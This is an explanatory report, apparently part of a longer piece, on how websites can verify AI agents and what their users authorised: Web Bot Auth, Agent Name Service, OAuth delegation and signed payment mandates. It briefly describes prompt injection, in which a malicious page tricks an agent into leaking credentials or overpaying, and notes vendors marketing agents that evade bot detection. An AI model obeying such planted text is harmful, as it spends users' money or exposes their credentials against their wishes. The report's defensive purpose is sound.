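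Even a prompt revocation often had no effect. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Yabing Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Many browsers didn't properly check whether a certificate had been revoked, and none of the mobile browsers checked at all. Google sent Chrome a short list of revocations, but the list covered only 0.35% of all revoked certificates.

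CAs are also sometimes slow to revoke certificates. They have 24 hours to do so once they learn that a certificate's key is compromised. eMudhra missed that deadline for four certificates in an earlier case. In its incident report, *emSign PKI Services* (naveen.ml), the company blamed an internal failure and, in part, a customer who didn't respond. Mozilla (2024) presented a tally of CA incidents that included 25 late revocations of site certificates. CAs have a reason to delay, because revoking on time may take a customer's website offline.

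Browser makers now send revocations directly to their users. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla blocked the eight eMudhra intermediates less than three hours after receiving Wayne's report, and Firefox users didn't have to update or restart. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block in Chrome.

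Software outside browsers took longer to fix. Jackson notes that eMudhra's own revocation was enough only for programs that reliably check for revocation and refuse to connect if they get no answer. Python, Node.js, Go and the download tool curl all needed new versions or new lists of trusted CAs. Apple fixed the command-line tools on Macs on 9 November, more than three weeks after the report. Developers often write agents in Python or Node.js, so an agent that uses those platforms' libraries to fetch pages can have weaker protection than its user's browser.

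The industry has increasingly turned to certificates that expire before revocation matters much. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted on Apple's proposal to shorten the maximum lifetime from 398 days. Four browser makers and 25 CAs voted in favour, five CAs abstained, and no one voted against it. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, when CAs will also have to recheck who controls a domain at least every ten days.

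Someone who steals a site's key will then have at most 47 days to use it, which is still a long time for a spy. The false Google certificate dated from 10 July 2011, so under a 47-day limit it would have expired on 26 August, after weeks of interception and only two days before the Gmail user's post. The limit would not have helped with eMudhra either, because anyone who holds an intermediate CA's key can sign a new certificate whenever the last one expires. Short lifetimes work best against ordinary thefts and forgotten certificates, which are much more common.

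With agents, rail.example would face the same choice as the browser if it asked courier.example whether Ana's permission still holds and got no reply. If it sells the ticket anyway, a thief can use a revoked permission by blocking the reply. If it refuses, a fault at courier.example stops every customer's purchase. A permission that expires in minutes would make this check less important.

### Two companies called Stripe, Inc

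Extended validation (EV) put a company's verified name beside the web address, but a verified name could still mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware, and US states don't stop a company from taking a name already registered in another state. Carroll then obtained an EV certificate for his company. The registration cost $100 and the certificate $77, and the work took less than an hour. At the time, Safari showed the verified company name in place of the web address, so on an iPhone or Mac, Carroll's site could look just like the real one.

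The CA had checked everything correctly, since Carroll's company existed and was named Stripe, Inc. The certificate also listed the state and registration number, which distinguished the two companies, but hardly anyone would have looked for them or known which number was right.

Google tested whether people used the company name at all. In a Chrome field experiment reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues showed some users the usual EV display and others only what an ordinary certificate would produce. If people relied on the name, they should have behaved more cautiously when it was missing, but most measures of behaviour didn't change.

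The experiment removed the company name from genuine sites, so it didn't directly test whether the display protected anyone from fraudulent ones. The researchers also ran three surveys in which people looked at login pages with different displays of the company name or web address. None of the 14 variations significantly improved their understanding of whose page it was or whether it was secure. Safari had already dropped the company name when Chrome moved it into a menu in September 2019, and Firefox did the same as Chrome the next month.

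The extra checks for EV certificates also brought more mistakes. Mozilla's 2024 tally included 22 incidents of wrongly issued EV certificates and nine of domain-validated ones, although domain-validated certificates are far more common. An incident can involve one certificate or thousands, so these figures aren't error rates. Software can check control of a domain, but checking a legal identity involves company registers, addresses and people typing in the details, which leaves more room for error.

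Software that read the registration number could always distinguish the Kentucky company from the Delaware one. That would help the railway only if it already knew which company it meant to deal with, and at first contact it doesn't.

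## How can a site check who runs an agent?

Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major's signing scheme, identifies an agent by the web address where its operator publishes public keys, rather than by a company name. The agent's signatures follow RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request.

The IETF's working group on the subject adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026 and intends it to become a standard.

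### A key file and three headers

An operator starts by publishing a key directory, a file that lists its public keys. The company at courier.example would put the file on its own website, at /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. When Ana's agent orders the ticket, its request could look like this, with descriptions in place of the long strings:

```
POST /tickets/buy
Host: rail.example
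Content-Digest:  (hash of the order)
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://courier.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1"
                 "@method" "@path" "content-digest");
                 created=1796385600; expires=1796385660;
                 keyid="(fingerprint of the public key)";
                 nonce="(random string)"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature:       sig1=(the signature)
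```

Signature-Agent gives the location of the keys, and Signature contains the signature. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, along with the signature's parameters. All three use the label sig1 so that the site can match them when a request has more than one signature.

| Entry in Signature-Input | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | The site's name, here rail.example | Yes, unless the agent signs the full address |
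| signature-agent | The address where the keys are | Yes |
| @method, @path | The type of request (POST submits data) and the page | No |
| content-digest | A hash of the order | No |
| created, expires | The signature's start and end, in seconds since 1970 | Yes |
| keyid | A fingerprint computed from the public key | Yes |
| nonce | A random string that the agent uses only once | No |
| tag | A marker for Web Bot Auth signatures | Yes |

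The railway's server then does the following:

1. It reads the address in Signature-Agent and fetches courier.example's key directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches keyid.
3. It checks the tag and the times.
4. It verifies the signature against the covered parts of the request it actually received.
5. It hashes the order and compares the result with Content-Digest.

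In most deployments a company such as Cloudflare does this work for the site, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

If the railway can't fetch the keys, it can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request like one from any other unidentified visitor. A failed fetch may only mean that courier.example's web server is down.

A site also has to remember which address each key came from. Suppose crook.example publishes a key and sends the railway a signed request, so that the railway stores the key. crook.example then signs a second request with the same key but names courier.example in Signature-Agent. If the railway looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it would find the key, verify the signature and attribute the request to courier.example. courier.example couldn't notice or stop this, because the railway never fetches its directory.

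Fetching keys is also risky because strangers choose the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine on the railway's internal network, or of a file too large to handle. The draft therefore tells sites to refuse private addresses and to limit the size and duration of each fetch.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature ties the parts of a request that it covers to a key published at courier.example. This lets rail.example recognise the same visitor next time and count, limit or block its requests, as it now does with network addresses. The name stays the same when the operator changes hosting companies. It can also stay the same when the operator changes keys, because the operator can publish a new key beside the old one and remove the old one later.

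A signature doesn't show that the operator is honest, and an operator that a site has blocked can start again under a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Signatures therefore work better for listing the agents a site welcomes than for listing those it bans.

The signature also doesn't identify Ana or specify what she allowed the agent to do. The agent could add a signed header describing its purpose, but the railway would have to trust courier.example that the description was accurate.

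Sometimes the address doesn't belong to the company that runs the agent. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service where other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with a key for the whole service. Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Until then, if courier.example ran its agent there, the railway would learn only that the request came from Amazon's service, which other companies also use. Shared mail servers have the same weakness.

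### Replay and stolen keys

Because every signature must cover the site's name, a hotel that receives a signed request from Ana's agent can't reuse the signature at rail.example. Reuse within one site is harder to prevent. The minimum signature covers only the site's name and the address of the keys, so until it expires, anyone who obtains it can attach it to a request for a different page or order on the same site. HTTPS hides the signature from eavesdroppers, but a company that relays the traffic or anyone with access to server logs that include it could see it.

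Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which is a long time to leave a purchase open to misuse. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused nonces.

The agent can narrow the signature by covering the method and the page, as in the example. But the order is in the body of the request, which the signature doesn't cover unless the agent adds a Content-Digest and signs that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because an agent would have to hold a whole upload in memory to hash it before sending. That is sensible for a crawler, but the body of Ana's request contains the train, the fare and the refund condition, and without the digest someone could alter all three while the signature remained valid. A site can refuse a request and reply with a list of what the agent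 must sign, so the railway could require the digest only at checkout.

Even a signature that covers everything doesn't stop an attacker from sending a copy of the same order. The nonce helps only if the railway stores each nonce it receives until the signature expires. If the railway has many servers, they must share those records, or the attacker can send the copy to a different server.

If a thief steals courier.example's private key, the company can remove the public key from its directory and shorten the lifetime of its new signatures. Web Bot Auth has no other way to revoke a key, and the company cannot alert sites. Each site stops accepting the stolen key when it next refreshes its copy of the directory. In the draft's example, a copy may be up to a day old, so a stolen key remains usable for much less time than a website's stolen key would.

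A site must keep its stored keys when it can't reach the directory. Otherwise an outage at courier.example would lock out all its customers at once. Browsers made the same compromise with OCSP, and the drawback is also the same: until the site can reach the directory again, it can't learn that a key has been removed from it.

### Signature Agent Cards

A key directory contains little besides keys. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a companion file, the Signature Agent Card, in which an operator describes its agent. The card can give a name, a contact address, the location of the keys, the purpose of the visits and the number of requests a site should expect. It can also state whether the agent acts on a user's request or crawls on its own. Almost every entry is optional, and some formats in the draft are still undecided, including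 the one for telling sites how to slow an agent down.

The railway can verify that the card came from courier.example but not that its contents are true. For example, an operator could label a crawler as an agent that acts for users. The contact address may be the most useful entry, because a site can use it to report misuse of the operator's name.

Guerreiro and colleagues also define a registry, a list of addresses of such cards. Anyone can publish a registry, so the format does not determine who decides which agents belong on it.

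### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives agents certificates and keeps a public record of their registrations. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (May 2025) proposed the original design, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, April 2026) substantially revised it.

Suppose seats.example wants to register the agent that searches for free seats:

1. It applies to a registration authority with its domain name and the version number of its software.
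2. The authority checks that it controls the domain, using ACME, the protocol through which Let's Encrypt checks websites.
3. The agent gets two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for seats.example. The other, from a private CA, contains the agent's full name, such as ans://v1.4.0.seats.example.
4. The authority records the registration in an append-only log, which works like the logs of Certificate Transparency.
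5. The company at seats.example adds DNS records that point to the log entry and give the fingerprints of its certificates.

courier.example's agent can choose how much to check when it calls this one. Courtney and colleagues call checking only the ordinary website certificate Bronze. Comparing the certificate with the fingerprint in DNS raises the level to Silver, and checking the log raises it to Gold. If the caller can't reach the log, it falls back to a lower level and notes that it did so.

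The seat-finding agent can in turn ask its caller for the second certificate. This lets the caller prove its name during the TLS connection, an ability that browser makers are removing from public certificates. But a site can check the second certificate only if it has already installed the private CA's root. Public CAs can't issue such certificates because industry rules don't allow names beginning with ans:// in website certificates.

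| | Web Bot Auth | Agent Name Service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identifier | The address of a key file | A domain name and a software version |
| Who checks the domain | The site, when it fetches the keys | A registration authority |
| What a site needs before first contact | Nothing | The private CA's root, to check a visitor's certificate |
| Withdrawing a stolen key | Remove it and wait for sites to refresh | Revoke the certificate and log the revocation |
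| Public history of changes | None | The log |

Web Bot Auth is much easier to adopt than ANS for an agent that visits ordinary websites. ANS suits agents that call one another repeatedly and handle enough money to justify registration.

ANS's supporters promise more than the April draft provides. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writes that ANS lets every business verify who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which helped write the standard and runs a registry. Under the draft, operators are supposed to register a new version whenever they change their software, and the log proves what they declared and when. Monitoring services compare the agent's published description and DNS records with the log, but they don't inspect the running program, which Courtney and colleagues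 leave to future work.

Sine describes a hypothetical supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps the agent's name and domain, and adjusts it to recommend the supplier's own products. If the supplier doesn't register the change, the log still shows the old version. A monitor might notice a new owner in the domain's registration data, but would probably notice nothing if the supplier had bought the whole company that owned the agent and left the domain in that company's name.

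The draft opens with a similar problem, in which a fraudster sets up a lookalike domain with a valid certificate and poses as a company's supplier. But the fraudster could also register that domain with ANS. In the 2025 design, the registration authority validated the applicant's legal entity, while the 2026 version requires only control of a domain. A company can add its legal identifier to earn a better score, and a cautious business could refuse to pay any agent without that identifier.

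Sine also expects agents to be able to confirm what other agents are authorised to do. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the Agent Name Service home page, claims less: "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Under the draft, a token would carry Ana's permission separately.

On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on ANS as a project. Eleven organisations support the specification, which now consists of seven draft documents. The clearest signs of use are in other agent software. A directory service called AGNTCY can verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder works with another project's format for finding agents. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* describes a working registry with a public log but doesn't give the number of registered agents. Nothing published so far suggests that ordinary shops or railways use ANS to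 check visitors.

### Who signs in 2026

Companies began using Web Bot Auth long before the working group adopted it. Cloudflare started accepting the signatures in July 2025 as one way for a bot to join its list of verified bots. In August it added a category for "signed agents", which act for end users (Lee, *The age of agents*). The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's public directory lists the address of an agent's keys and whether its operator or its end users direct it.

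Google published instructions for verifying its agent, Google-Agent, in May 2026. Rijo reports that Google calls the signatures experimental and signs only some requests. Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and DNS, with signatures as a supplement. Google employs one of the draft's two authors, so its caution probably reflects the state of the technology more than doubt about the idea.

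Meta also began signing some requests from its agent Muse around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Few requests carried a signature at first. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports these findings by the bot-detection company DataDome.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and network addresses that sites could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. The count of signers is from the end of 2025 and is already out of date.

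No one seems to have published what share of agent traffic is signed. Cloudflare could probably calculate it for its own network, since it checks the signatures. Observations from two security firms allow a rough inference. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that Muse sent most of the AI agent requests HUMAN Security saw in one month. If Muse still signs as rarely as DataDome found, most of those requests had no signature. This applies only to agents that HUMAN recognises, and agents that hide are less likely both to sign and to appear in its count.

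### Why would an agent declare itself?

Signing makes an agent easy to block. Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests, and Lee reports that Cloudflare always gives it a bot score of 1, which marks traffic as certainly automated. A site that blocks low-scoring traffic would block it unless the site exempted signed agents. Signing also makes an agent easier to charge. Cloudflare began accepting signatures for verified bots on the same day it opened a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for access. Rijo argues that the timing was deliberate, because a site can't bill a crawler it can't identify.

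Agents can often get into a site without identifying themselves. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. An agent would gain no access at most of these sites by signing. DataDome sells protection against bots and benefits from alarming figures, but the result is consistent with how poorly Cloudflare's detector performed in the test by Wang and colleagues. Some developers advertise their ability to avoid detection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Browser Use promotes its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

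An agent in Ana's own browser has the least reason to sign, because the railway will usually mistake it for Ana. If the railway treats declared agents worse than undeclared ones, it will mostly punish honest operators and encourage the others to hide their agents.

A site also can't assume that every visitor without a signature is hiding something. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests have no signature, and that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a program.

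One reason for operators to sign is protection from impostors. Anyone can copy the name "Muse" into a scraper, and a site that responds by blocking the name also blocks Meta's customers. With signatures, the site can block the copies and admit the original. This helps companies whose names impostors want to copy, much as DMARC first helped banks and shops, but a new operator gains little from it.

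Another reason for an AI company to identify its agent is to keep sites from mistaking it for a crawler. Cloudflare reports in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of the crawler requests it sees are now for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. A railway might want to block those crawlers and still sell a ticket to Ana. If it can't distinguish her agent from a crawler, it may block both, and her agent can't buy a ticket without visiting the site. An AI company may not mind being blocked much if its agent only needs to read, since *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* found that many chatbots seem to take a site's content from search results instead of visiting it.

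That suggests asking for signatures at the checkout first. HUMAN found that most agent requests went to product and search pages, where a site loses little by serving an unknown visitor. The railway could leave its timetable open to everyone and reserve some advantages for signed agents when they log in or pay, such as higher request limits, fewer CAPTCHAs, or a booking page made for software. Operators seem to value such access. When Browserbase joined Cloudflare's programme, its chief executive said agents need "reliable, responsible web access".

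A single railway has little influence over agent operators, but a company that filters traffic for many websites could put pressure on them, as Google and Yahoo did on bulk email senders.

Legislators could require agents to declare themselves, but they have not clearly done so. Courtney and colleagues cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as a step towards mandatory identity for agents. That article is mainly about telling people, not web servers, when they are dealing with an AI system.

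Payment may provide a stronger incentive than either. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard built their schemes for agent purchases on the same signatures. If a card network covered the railway's losses from disputed purchases only when the agent had signed, the railway would have a reason to prefer signed agents, and operators would have a reason to sign. The network would then need to know more than which company sent the order, because most such disputes would be about whether Ana had agreed to it.

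## How can an agent prove what its user allowed?

Most proposals for recording what an agent's user allowed build on OAuth, which lets a program use part of an account without the user's password. The IETF's (2026) draft charter for its OAuth working group gives the example of a user who lets a photo-printing website fetch private pictures from a photo-sharing site without giving it control of the account there.

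Ana could authorise her agent in the same way, provided she has an account with the railway and the railway offers OAuth to its customers:

1. The company at courier.example registers its agent with the railway's authorisation server, login.rail.example, which issues permissions. The agent gets a client identifier. (In OAuth, a client is any program that asks for access.)
2. When Ana asks for a ticket, the agent opens login.rail.example in her browser and lists the permissions it wants, known as scopes. One might be "buy tickets".
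3. Ana logs in and approves. Her password goes only to the railway.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to courier.example with a one-time code.
5. courier.example proves its own identity to the authorisation server and exchanges the code for an access token. Someone who copied the code from Ana's browser couldn't do this.
6. The agent shows the token to the railway's booking service, which checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether it covers buying tickets.

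The booking service can verify a signed token by itself, or it can ask the authorisation server about the token each time.

### Where agents strain OAuth

In OAuth, step 1 traditionally happens in advance, but an agent that discovers the railway partway through Ana's errand hasn't registered there. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, handled this by letting any program register itself on the spot. South points out that a service that accepts every registration ends up with many anonymous clients.

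A newer method replaces registration with a web address. The agent gives an address at courier.example as its client identifier, and the authorisation server fetches a description of the agent from there. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft on using existing standards for agents, includes this method. Like a key directory in Web Bot Auth, the address proves only that the agent is connected to a domain.

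Step 3 requires Ana to be at a browser. If the agent finds a cheap fare at four in the morning but lacks a permission it needs, it has to wake her or wait. An existing OpenID standard, CIBA, lets the authorisation server send an approval request to her phone. Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task. *Deferred Token Response* (Jacobsen, de Oliveira Niero and Gerber, 2026) proposes a general way to wait, in which the server gives the agent a code and the agent checks at intervals whether its token is ready.

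The agent also has to request permissions before it knows which ones it will use, so agents tend to ask for everything they might need. Cloudflare responded by letting developers mark some permissions as optional, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026). Ana could then decline the optional ones, but the developer still decides which ones those are. A scope such as "buy tickets" is also too broad for her errand, since it would let the agent buy a non-refundable ticket for 340 euros.

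An agent that clicks through the railway's ordinary web pages with Ana's cookies bypasses OAuth. To prevent this, the railway would have to build a booking service for programs and give agents a reason to use it.

### Two tokens for one ticket

Suppose the agent does use the railway's booking service, and Ana has approved. If the agent impersonates her, the contents of its token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
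  "aud": "https://booking.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "buy-tickets",
  "exp": 1796386200
}
```

The entry "iss" names the issuer, "aud" the service that should accept the token, and "sub" (subject) the account holder. The token expires at the time in "exp", ten minutes after the agent received it. The booking service would treat the agent's order as Ana's own.

With delegation, the token has one more entry:

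```
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "https://courier.example/agent" },
  "scope": "buy-tickets",
  "exp": 1796386200
}
```

The "act" (actor) entry comes from the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, which also allows one actor entry to contain another when several agents are involved. The railway can now treat the agent differently from Ana, for example by letting it buy tickets but not change her address or password.

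Naming both the user and the agent doesn't limit what the agent may buy, so the delegation token would permit the 340-euro ticket just as the impersonation token would.

### Limiting where, by whom and for what

The "aud" entry restricts the token to one service, much as the site's name does in a Web Bot Auth signature. The restriction works only if each service rejects tokens meant for other services.

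A thief who steals a bearer token can use it at the service that accepts it. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes key binding as the remedy, which ties the token to the agent's public key. The agent must then prove with each request that it holds the matching private key, so a thief can't use the token without that key.

DPoP, OAuth's existing method for this, has the agent sign the request's type and destination address, but not the order. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026) describes an alternative based on the signing standard behind Web Bot Auth. With this method, the agent's signature can also cover a hash of the order.

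The remaining limits concern the purchase. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces a short scope with a structured description. For Ana's ticket, it could look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "rail-ticket-purchase",
  "actions": ["buy"],
  "purpose": "one train journey for Ana",
  "quantity": 1,
  "price_below": { "amount": "200.00", "currency": "EUR" },
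  "refundable": true,
  "valid_until": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z"
}]
```

The agent sends this description when it asks for permission, Ana sees it when she approves, and the authorisation server copies it into the token. The booking service can then refuse the 240-euro fare by itself. The token still expires after ten minutes, but the agent can get new ones until Friday at 18:00 without asking Ana again.

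The standard defines the overall structure, but each service defines most of the fields. If rail.example uses "price_below" and another railway uses "max_fare", an agent that has never visited the second railway needs to learn its format first. The IETF working group heard a talk in July 2026 on publishing descriptions of such formats. "Purpose" is harder to enforce than price, because the booking service can read the word "journey" but can't tell whether Ana needs the ticket.

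*DAAP* (2026), a draft profile of OAuth for agents, combines human consent with tokens restricted to one service and one key. It shows that much of the technology needed already exists, but each site has to enable it.

### Who should sign the permission?

In the example, the railway's own server signs the token. South and colleagues proposed in January 2025 that the user should sign the permission instead. Their design uses three credentials:

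- A user ID token identifies Ana. It comes from an OpenID provider, the kind of service behind "Sign in with Google".
- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token states what the agent may do and until when. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, and Ana signs it.

Ana first logs in to the OpenID provider and registers her agent there, or the agent's maker does this for her in the background. Any site that trusts the provider can then check all three credentials. South and colleagues also suggest that the delegation token include a short statement of the agent's goal, so that a site can direct the agent to the right page.

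The July 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues uses ordinary OAuth to record the user's permission, without adding a new credential. Ana approves at an authorisation server, which issues an access token that names her in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", an entry that OAuth tokens already use for the program that requested them. Much of the draft concerns how the agent gets and protects its own keys. For example, the AI model must never see the agent's credentials, because a malicious web page could trick the model into revealing them.

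| | South and colleagues | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the permission | The user | The authorisation server |
| What identifies the agent | A separate agent-ID token | An entry in the access token |
| Whom the site has to trust | The user's OpenID provider | An authorisation server |
| Turning a wish into rules | An AI model drafts them and the user checks | Out of scope |
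| Withdrawal | Expiry or a revocation address in the token | Short-lived tokens and revocation notices |

Ana's signature would be better evidence in a dispute with the railway than a record issued by the railway's server. If that record were the only one, she would have to trust the railway's account of what she had agreed to. But to sign, she needs a key that she can keep safe and replace if she loses her phone, and sites need a way to connect that key to her. PGP never solved this problem for ordinary email users. The design by Kasselman and colleagues avoids it, so it is easier to introduce at sites that already use OAuth.

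First contact remains difficult in both designs. If Ana has no account with rail.example, its authorisation server has no user to prompt for approval. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an agent could take a token from a server where Ana has an account, exchange it for a signed grant, and present the grant to the railway's server. The railway would have to trust the server that signed the grant. One version relies on an identity provider that all the services trust, which Kasselman and colleagues say is typical within businesses.

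Neither work reports a trial in which ordinary users authorised agents to act on unfamiliar sites, so we don't know how often people would approve the wrong limits, or how many sites would check them. Brennenstuhl, in *Agent authorization, on the record*, has begun to collect narrower evidence on which of MCP's 23 authorisation requirements each of 39 public servers meets. By 3 November 2026, the project had observations for 611 of the 897 pairs of server and requirement. These can show which features a server offers, but not whether it enforces a limit like Ana's.

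### Extend OAuth or replace it?

By summer 2026, George Fletcher had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, using Claude to find and evaluate them, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He argued that agents need a richer form of delegation than a "sub" (subject) and an "act" (actor), and mentioned parents acting for children as one case to consider. Several members of the OAuth group complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

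Dick Hardt went further, saying that OAuth lacks the right foundation. He is developing a separate protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. In *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an agent must sign every request with a key bound to its token, a binding that is optional in OAuth. Pieter Kasselman distinguished repairs that would help existing OAuth services soon from infrastructure replacements that could take nearly a decade. The history of email supports starting with the repairs, since DMARC took many years to reach most large domains even though it reused SPF and DKIM.

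On 14 September the group was still debating whether to add the key-binding method that Bormann describes when OAuth already has DPoP. A second method might suit agents that already sign their requests, but sites would have to support both or choose between them. On 3 December Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the group to take up a much smaller change, a setting that lets an authorisation server announce that it requires DPoP.

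In November the group met with WIMSE, another IETF group, which works on identifying running software. Flanagan reports that they discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it, which OAuth has often blurred. Suppose courier.example runs ten thousand copies of its agent under one client identifier, and a malicious web page takes control of one. If the railway can't tell the copies apart, it has to block all or none. Kasselman and colleagues require an identifier for every agent, but a separate identifier for each copy would give sites another way to follow a user's activity.

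### From a wish to a rule

All these designs need precise limits, and people rarely give them. For example, "a refundable ticket for under 200 euros" doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a 196-euro fare with a 6-euro booking fee, or a ticket that the railway will refund minus 30 euros. A program can enforce either interpretation, but someone has to choose which one it should use.

South and colleagues propose that Ana write her wish in plain language, an AI model translate it into structured rules, and Ana check the result. They regard plain language as too unreliable to enforce by itself, since a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They recommend first limiting which resources the agent can reach, because software can check this reliably, and then adding plain-language instructions about the task as guidance. Even if a web page tricks the agent,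 the agent can't use anything outside those limits.

This works well for a folder of files but less well for a purchase. Ana's agent needs access to the railway's checkout, where the main risk is that it buys the wrong ticket. The rule can set the price and refund conditions in structured fields if the railway provides them. But "a train that gets me there comfortably before the meeting" requires judgement, so the rule has to either leave the agent some freedom or specify an arrival time instead.

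The translation can also go wrong without Ana noticing. South and colleagues warn that people may overlook subtle errors, particularly in long rules, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into drafting a broader permission than the user intended. They leave testing the translation's accuracy to future work. A useful test would be to give people errands with known limits, insert errors into some of the drafted rules, and count how many people catch them.

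*OAuth Mission* (2026), an individual draft from July, moves part of the translation to the authorisation server. The agent submits a structured description of the task, with its goal, resources and constraints, and the server determines which permissions the task needs. The railway's server would apply the railway's own definitions of its fares and refund conditions, which courier.example's model might misinterpret. But the railway is also the seller, and might prefer a generous interpretation of Ana's budget. Asking Ana to approve the finished rule reduces that risk only if she reads it.

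### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have developed these ideas furthest, because card payments already have dispute procedures and someone has to bear the loss when a customer denies having agreed. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. AP2 records the user's agreement in mandates, signed statements that a shop, bank or payment company can check later.

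In the design Google first published, Ana's purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns her request into an *intent mandate*, with the conditions and an expiry time. Ana reads it and signs it with a key on her phone.
2. The agent finds a refundable ticket for 184 euros. The railway signs an offer that fixes the ticket and the price.
3. If Ana is available, she signs this exact offer, which makes it a *cart mandate*. If she isn't, the agent relies on the intent mandate, and the railway can insist that she confirm.
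4. The agent asks the company that holds Ana's card details for a way to pay. A *payment mandate* informs the card network and her bank that an agent is involved and whether Ana was present.
5. The bank approves the payment or asks Ana to confirm it. The railway then issues the ticket and a receipt.

If Ana later disputes the charge, the bank can compare the receipt with what she signed. A cart mandate settles most questions because it specifies the ticket and the price. An intent mandate is more open to dispute because someone has to decide whether the ticket met her conditions.

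The card networks' schemes focus more on the agent and the card. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the operator enrolls with Visa, and its agent then signs its request to the shop. The agent can also pass on information about the customer and the payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a substitute for the card number that is tied to that agent, so a thief can't easily use it elsewhere. These schemes can complement AP2, because a shop wants to know both that the agent is genuine and that the customer agreed.

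Signatures don't stop an agent from using a mandate twice. Suppose the agent sends Ana's order, loses its connection before the receipt arrives, and tries again. Both orders have a valid signature and meet her conditions, so she could end up with two tickets. An attacker who copied the mandate could do the same on purpose. As with the nonces in Web Bot Auth, the railway can refuse a purchase number it has already seen. But if the intent mandate allows several railways, the agent could buy one ticket from each, and no railway would know about the other purchases. Only a company that sees all the payments, such as the bank or the company that holds her card details, could enforce a limit on the total.

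Two requests at the same moment can defeat even a shared limit. If Ana has allowed 200 euros in total and two orders for 184 euros arrive together, the program may check both against the full 200 before it subtracts either. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the money before issuing a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. Changing the amount or the recipient after approval makes the credential invalid. Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but their examples of the problem also include ordinary bank transfers, such as a payment on an approved invoice after someone has changed the account it goes to.

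A mandate also can't protect Ana from a poor choice within her limits. A travel site could plant text that persuades the agent to buy a ticket for 199 euros when one for the same journey is available for 120. The purchase would match what she signed, and the bank would have little reason to refund it.

### How often should the agent ask?

An agent that asked Ana to approve the exact details of every purchase would rarely exceed her wishes, but she would have to do much of the work she wanted to delegate. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex. Ana's signature would then show that she touched her phone, but it would be weak evidence that she agreed to the details.

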